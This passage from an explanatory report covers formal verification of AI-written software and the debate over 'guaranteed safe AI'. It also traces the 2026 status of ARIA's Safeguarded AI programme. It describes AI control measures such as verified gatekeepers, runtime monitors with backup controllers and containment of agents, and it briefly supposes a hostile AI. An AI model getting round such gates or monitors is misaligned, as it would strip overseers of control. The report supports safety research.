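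A wrong specification can also go unnoticed without any such manipulation. In the project described in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a language designed for proofs, and a tool confirmed every proof obligation. The software still had defects, including one in an implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption method with several security levels. A function packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct for the lowest level but wrong for the higher ones. The proofs succeeded, and the tests for the lowest level passed. The mistake was found only by tests that compared the results for the higher levels with known answers.

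A failed proof can also reveal that the specification is incomplete. *KVerus* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to write proofs about Rust programs. The system repeatedly failed to prove that one operation in the Asterinas operating system preserved the required invariants. The specification lacked some conditions, which a human expert then added. In another case, KVerus wrote more than 100 lines for a proof that an expert later wrote in 34. Both are valid, but the shorter proof will be easier to repair when the code changes.

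As AI takes over writing proofs, human work shifts towards specifications and assumptions. Ammann expects trust to be needed mainly there, and wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The tests with a removed guard are a simple tool of this kind, and an AI could run thousands of them overnight.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such proofs from software to the effects of AI on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification. In this report's terms, the world model supplies the state space and the operations, and the specification defines the violation set.

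The proponents first point out that testers can't try every input, and that a capable adversary may find one they missed. They want powerful AI to meet strict safety standards before anyone may use it, as aircraft and nuclear plants must.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson reply that nobody can build an adequate world model. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, but the harms people fear most happen in bodies and societies. Dickson argues that proving a DNA synthesis machine can never produce anything dangerous would require simulating what a new virus does in a human body. Nobody has such a simulation, or the detailed measurements it would need. It is even harder to model whether a chatbot's answer misleads people, because that depends on who reads it and what they do with it.

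Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on the subject, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model can be useful without being exact. It only has to over-approximate what can happen. For example, a model can show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its value. For viruses, Ammann suggests modelling whether any protein in the virus could interact with a human cell's surface in a way that lets the virus in. The machine would refuse every sequence for which this is possible, including some useful gene therapies.

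This is a better answer than simulating a whole body, but the biology is still very difficult. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that predicting the effects of DNA would require quantum chemistry and far more knowledge of the human body than anyone has. The test would also cover only one kind of harm, so a virus that destroys crops could pass it.

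In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, one of the proposal's co-authors, suggests that the machine should make only sequences from a list that a biosafety board has approved. This is a gate like the one on "pay", and engineers could plausibly prove that it works without modeling the biology. The proof would not show that the listed sequences are harmless, so the board would still have to judge that.

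Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé disputes this, because the specification can instead set a limit on the probability of harm. This promise is weaker, but the calculated probability is still only as accurate as the world model.

The central disagreement is whether an over-approximation of the open world can be both sound and useful. One broad enough to include everything that might happen may forbid nearly every action, as the assumption about ice kept the car from driving in a city. Nobody can prove that a narrower one still includes everything, since that is a claim about the world. Hatfield-Dodds calls the idea that useful and sound over-approximations are feasible "risible".

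Ammann accepts that the model may be wrong and proposes a monitor to compare its predictions with what happens. If they diverge, a simple backup controller takes over. The proof then needs to cover only the next few steps, enough to show that the backup could still recover. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitor but objects that a real guarantee would make it pointless. That is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed" but not of the design, because the proof holds only under its assumptions and the monitor can detect when one of them fails.

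Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann partly concedes this, saying that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open, and doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular people will do. Ammann recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and above all software, where better security would limit the damage a hostile AI could do. Hatfield-Dodds would also welcome more secure software, but considers it no substitute for making AI itself safe.

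On present evidence, the critics are right to doubt proofs of claims such as "this AI will never mislead anyone", because nobody can write down the violation set, let alone model the world around the AI. The proponents are also right that engineers can prove useful limits on what an AI can do through a digital gate, but neither side has shown how much of the danger from powerful AI such gates could remove.

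### Where Safeguarded AI stands in late 2026

The largest test of this idea that these sources describe is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research funding agency ARIA. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in critical industries. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

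ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million strand of the programme that was to develop specialised AI for the purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. The revised plan that Ammann published in May 2026 also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

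According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity. It has funded eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Earlier projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing to their scheduled end.

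ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, so they aren't an admission that the critics were right about world models. But the programme has moved to the area where the two sides disagree least. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to physical systems and to scientific models, where the goal may be to prove that a model is consistent rather than correct.

The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA is still accepting proposals. Each team can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. Teams must build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and state their assumptions and the attackers they have considered. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team of testers attacks each verified system.
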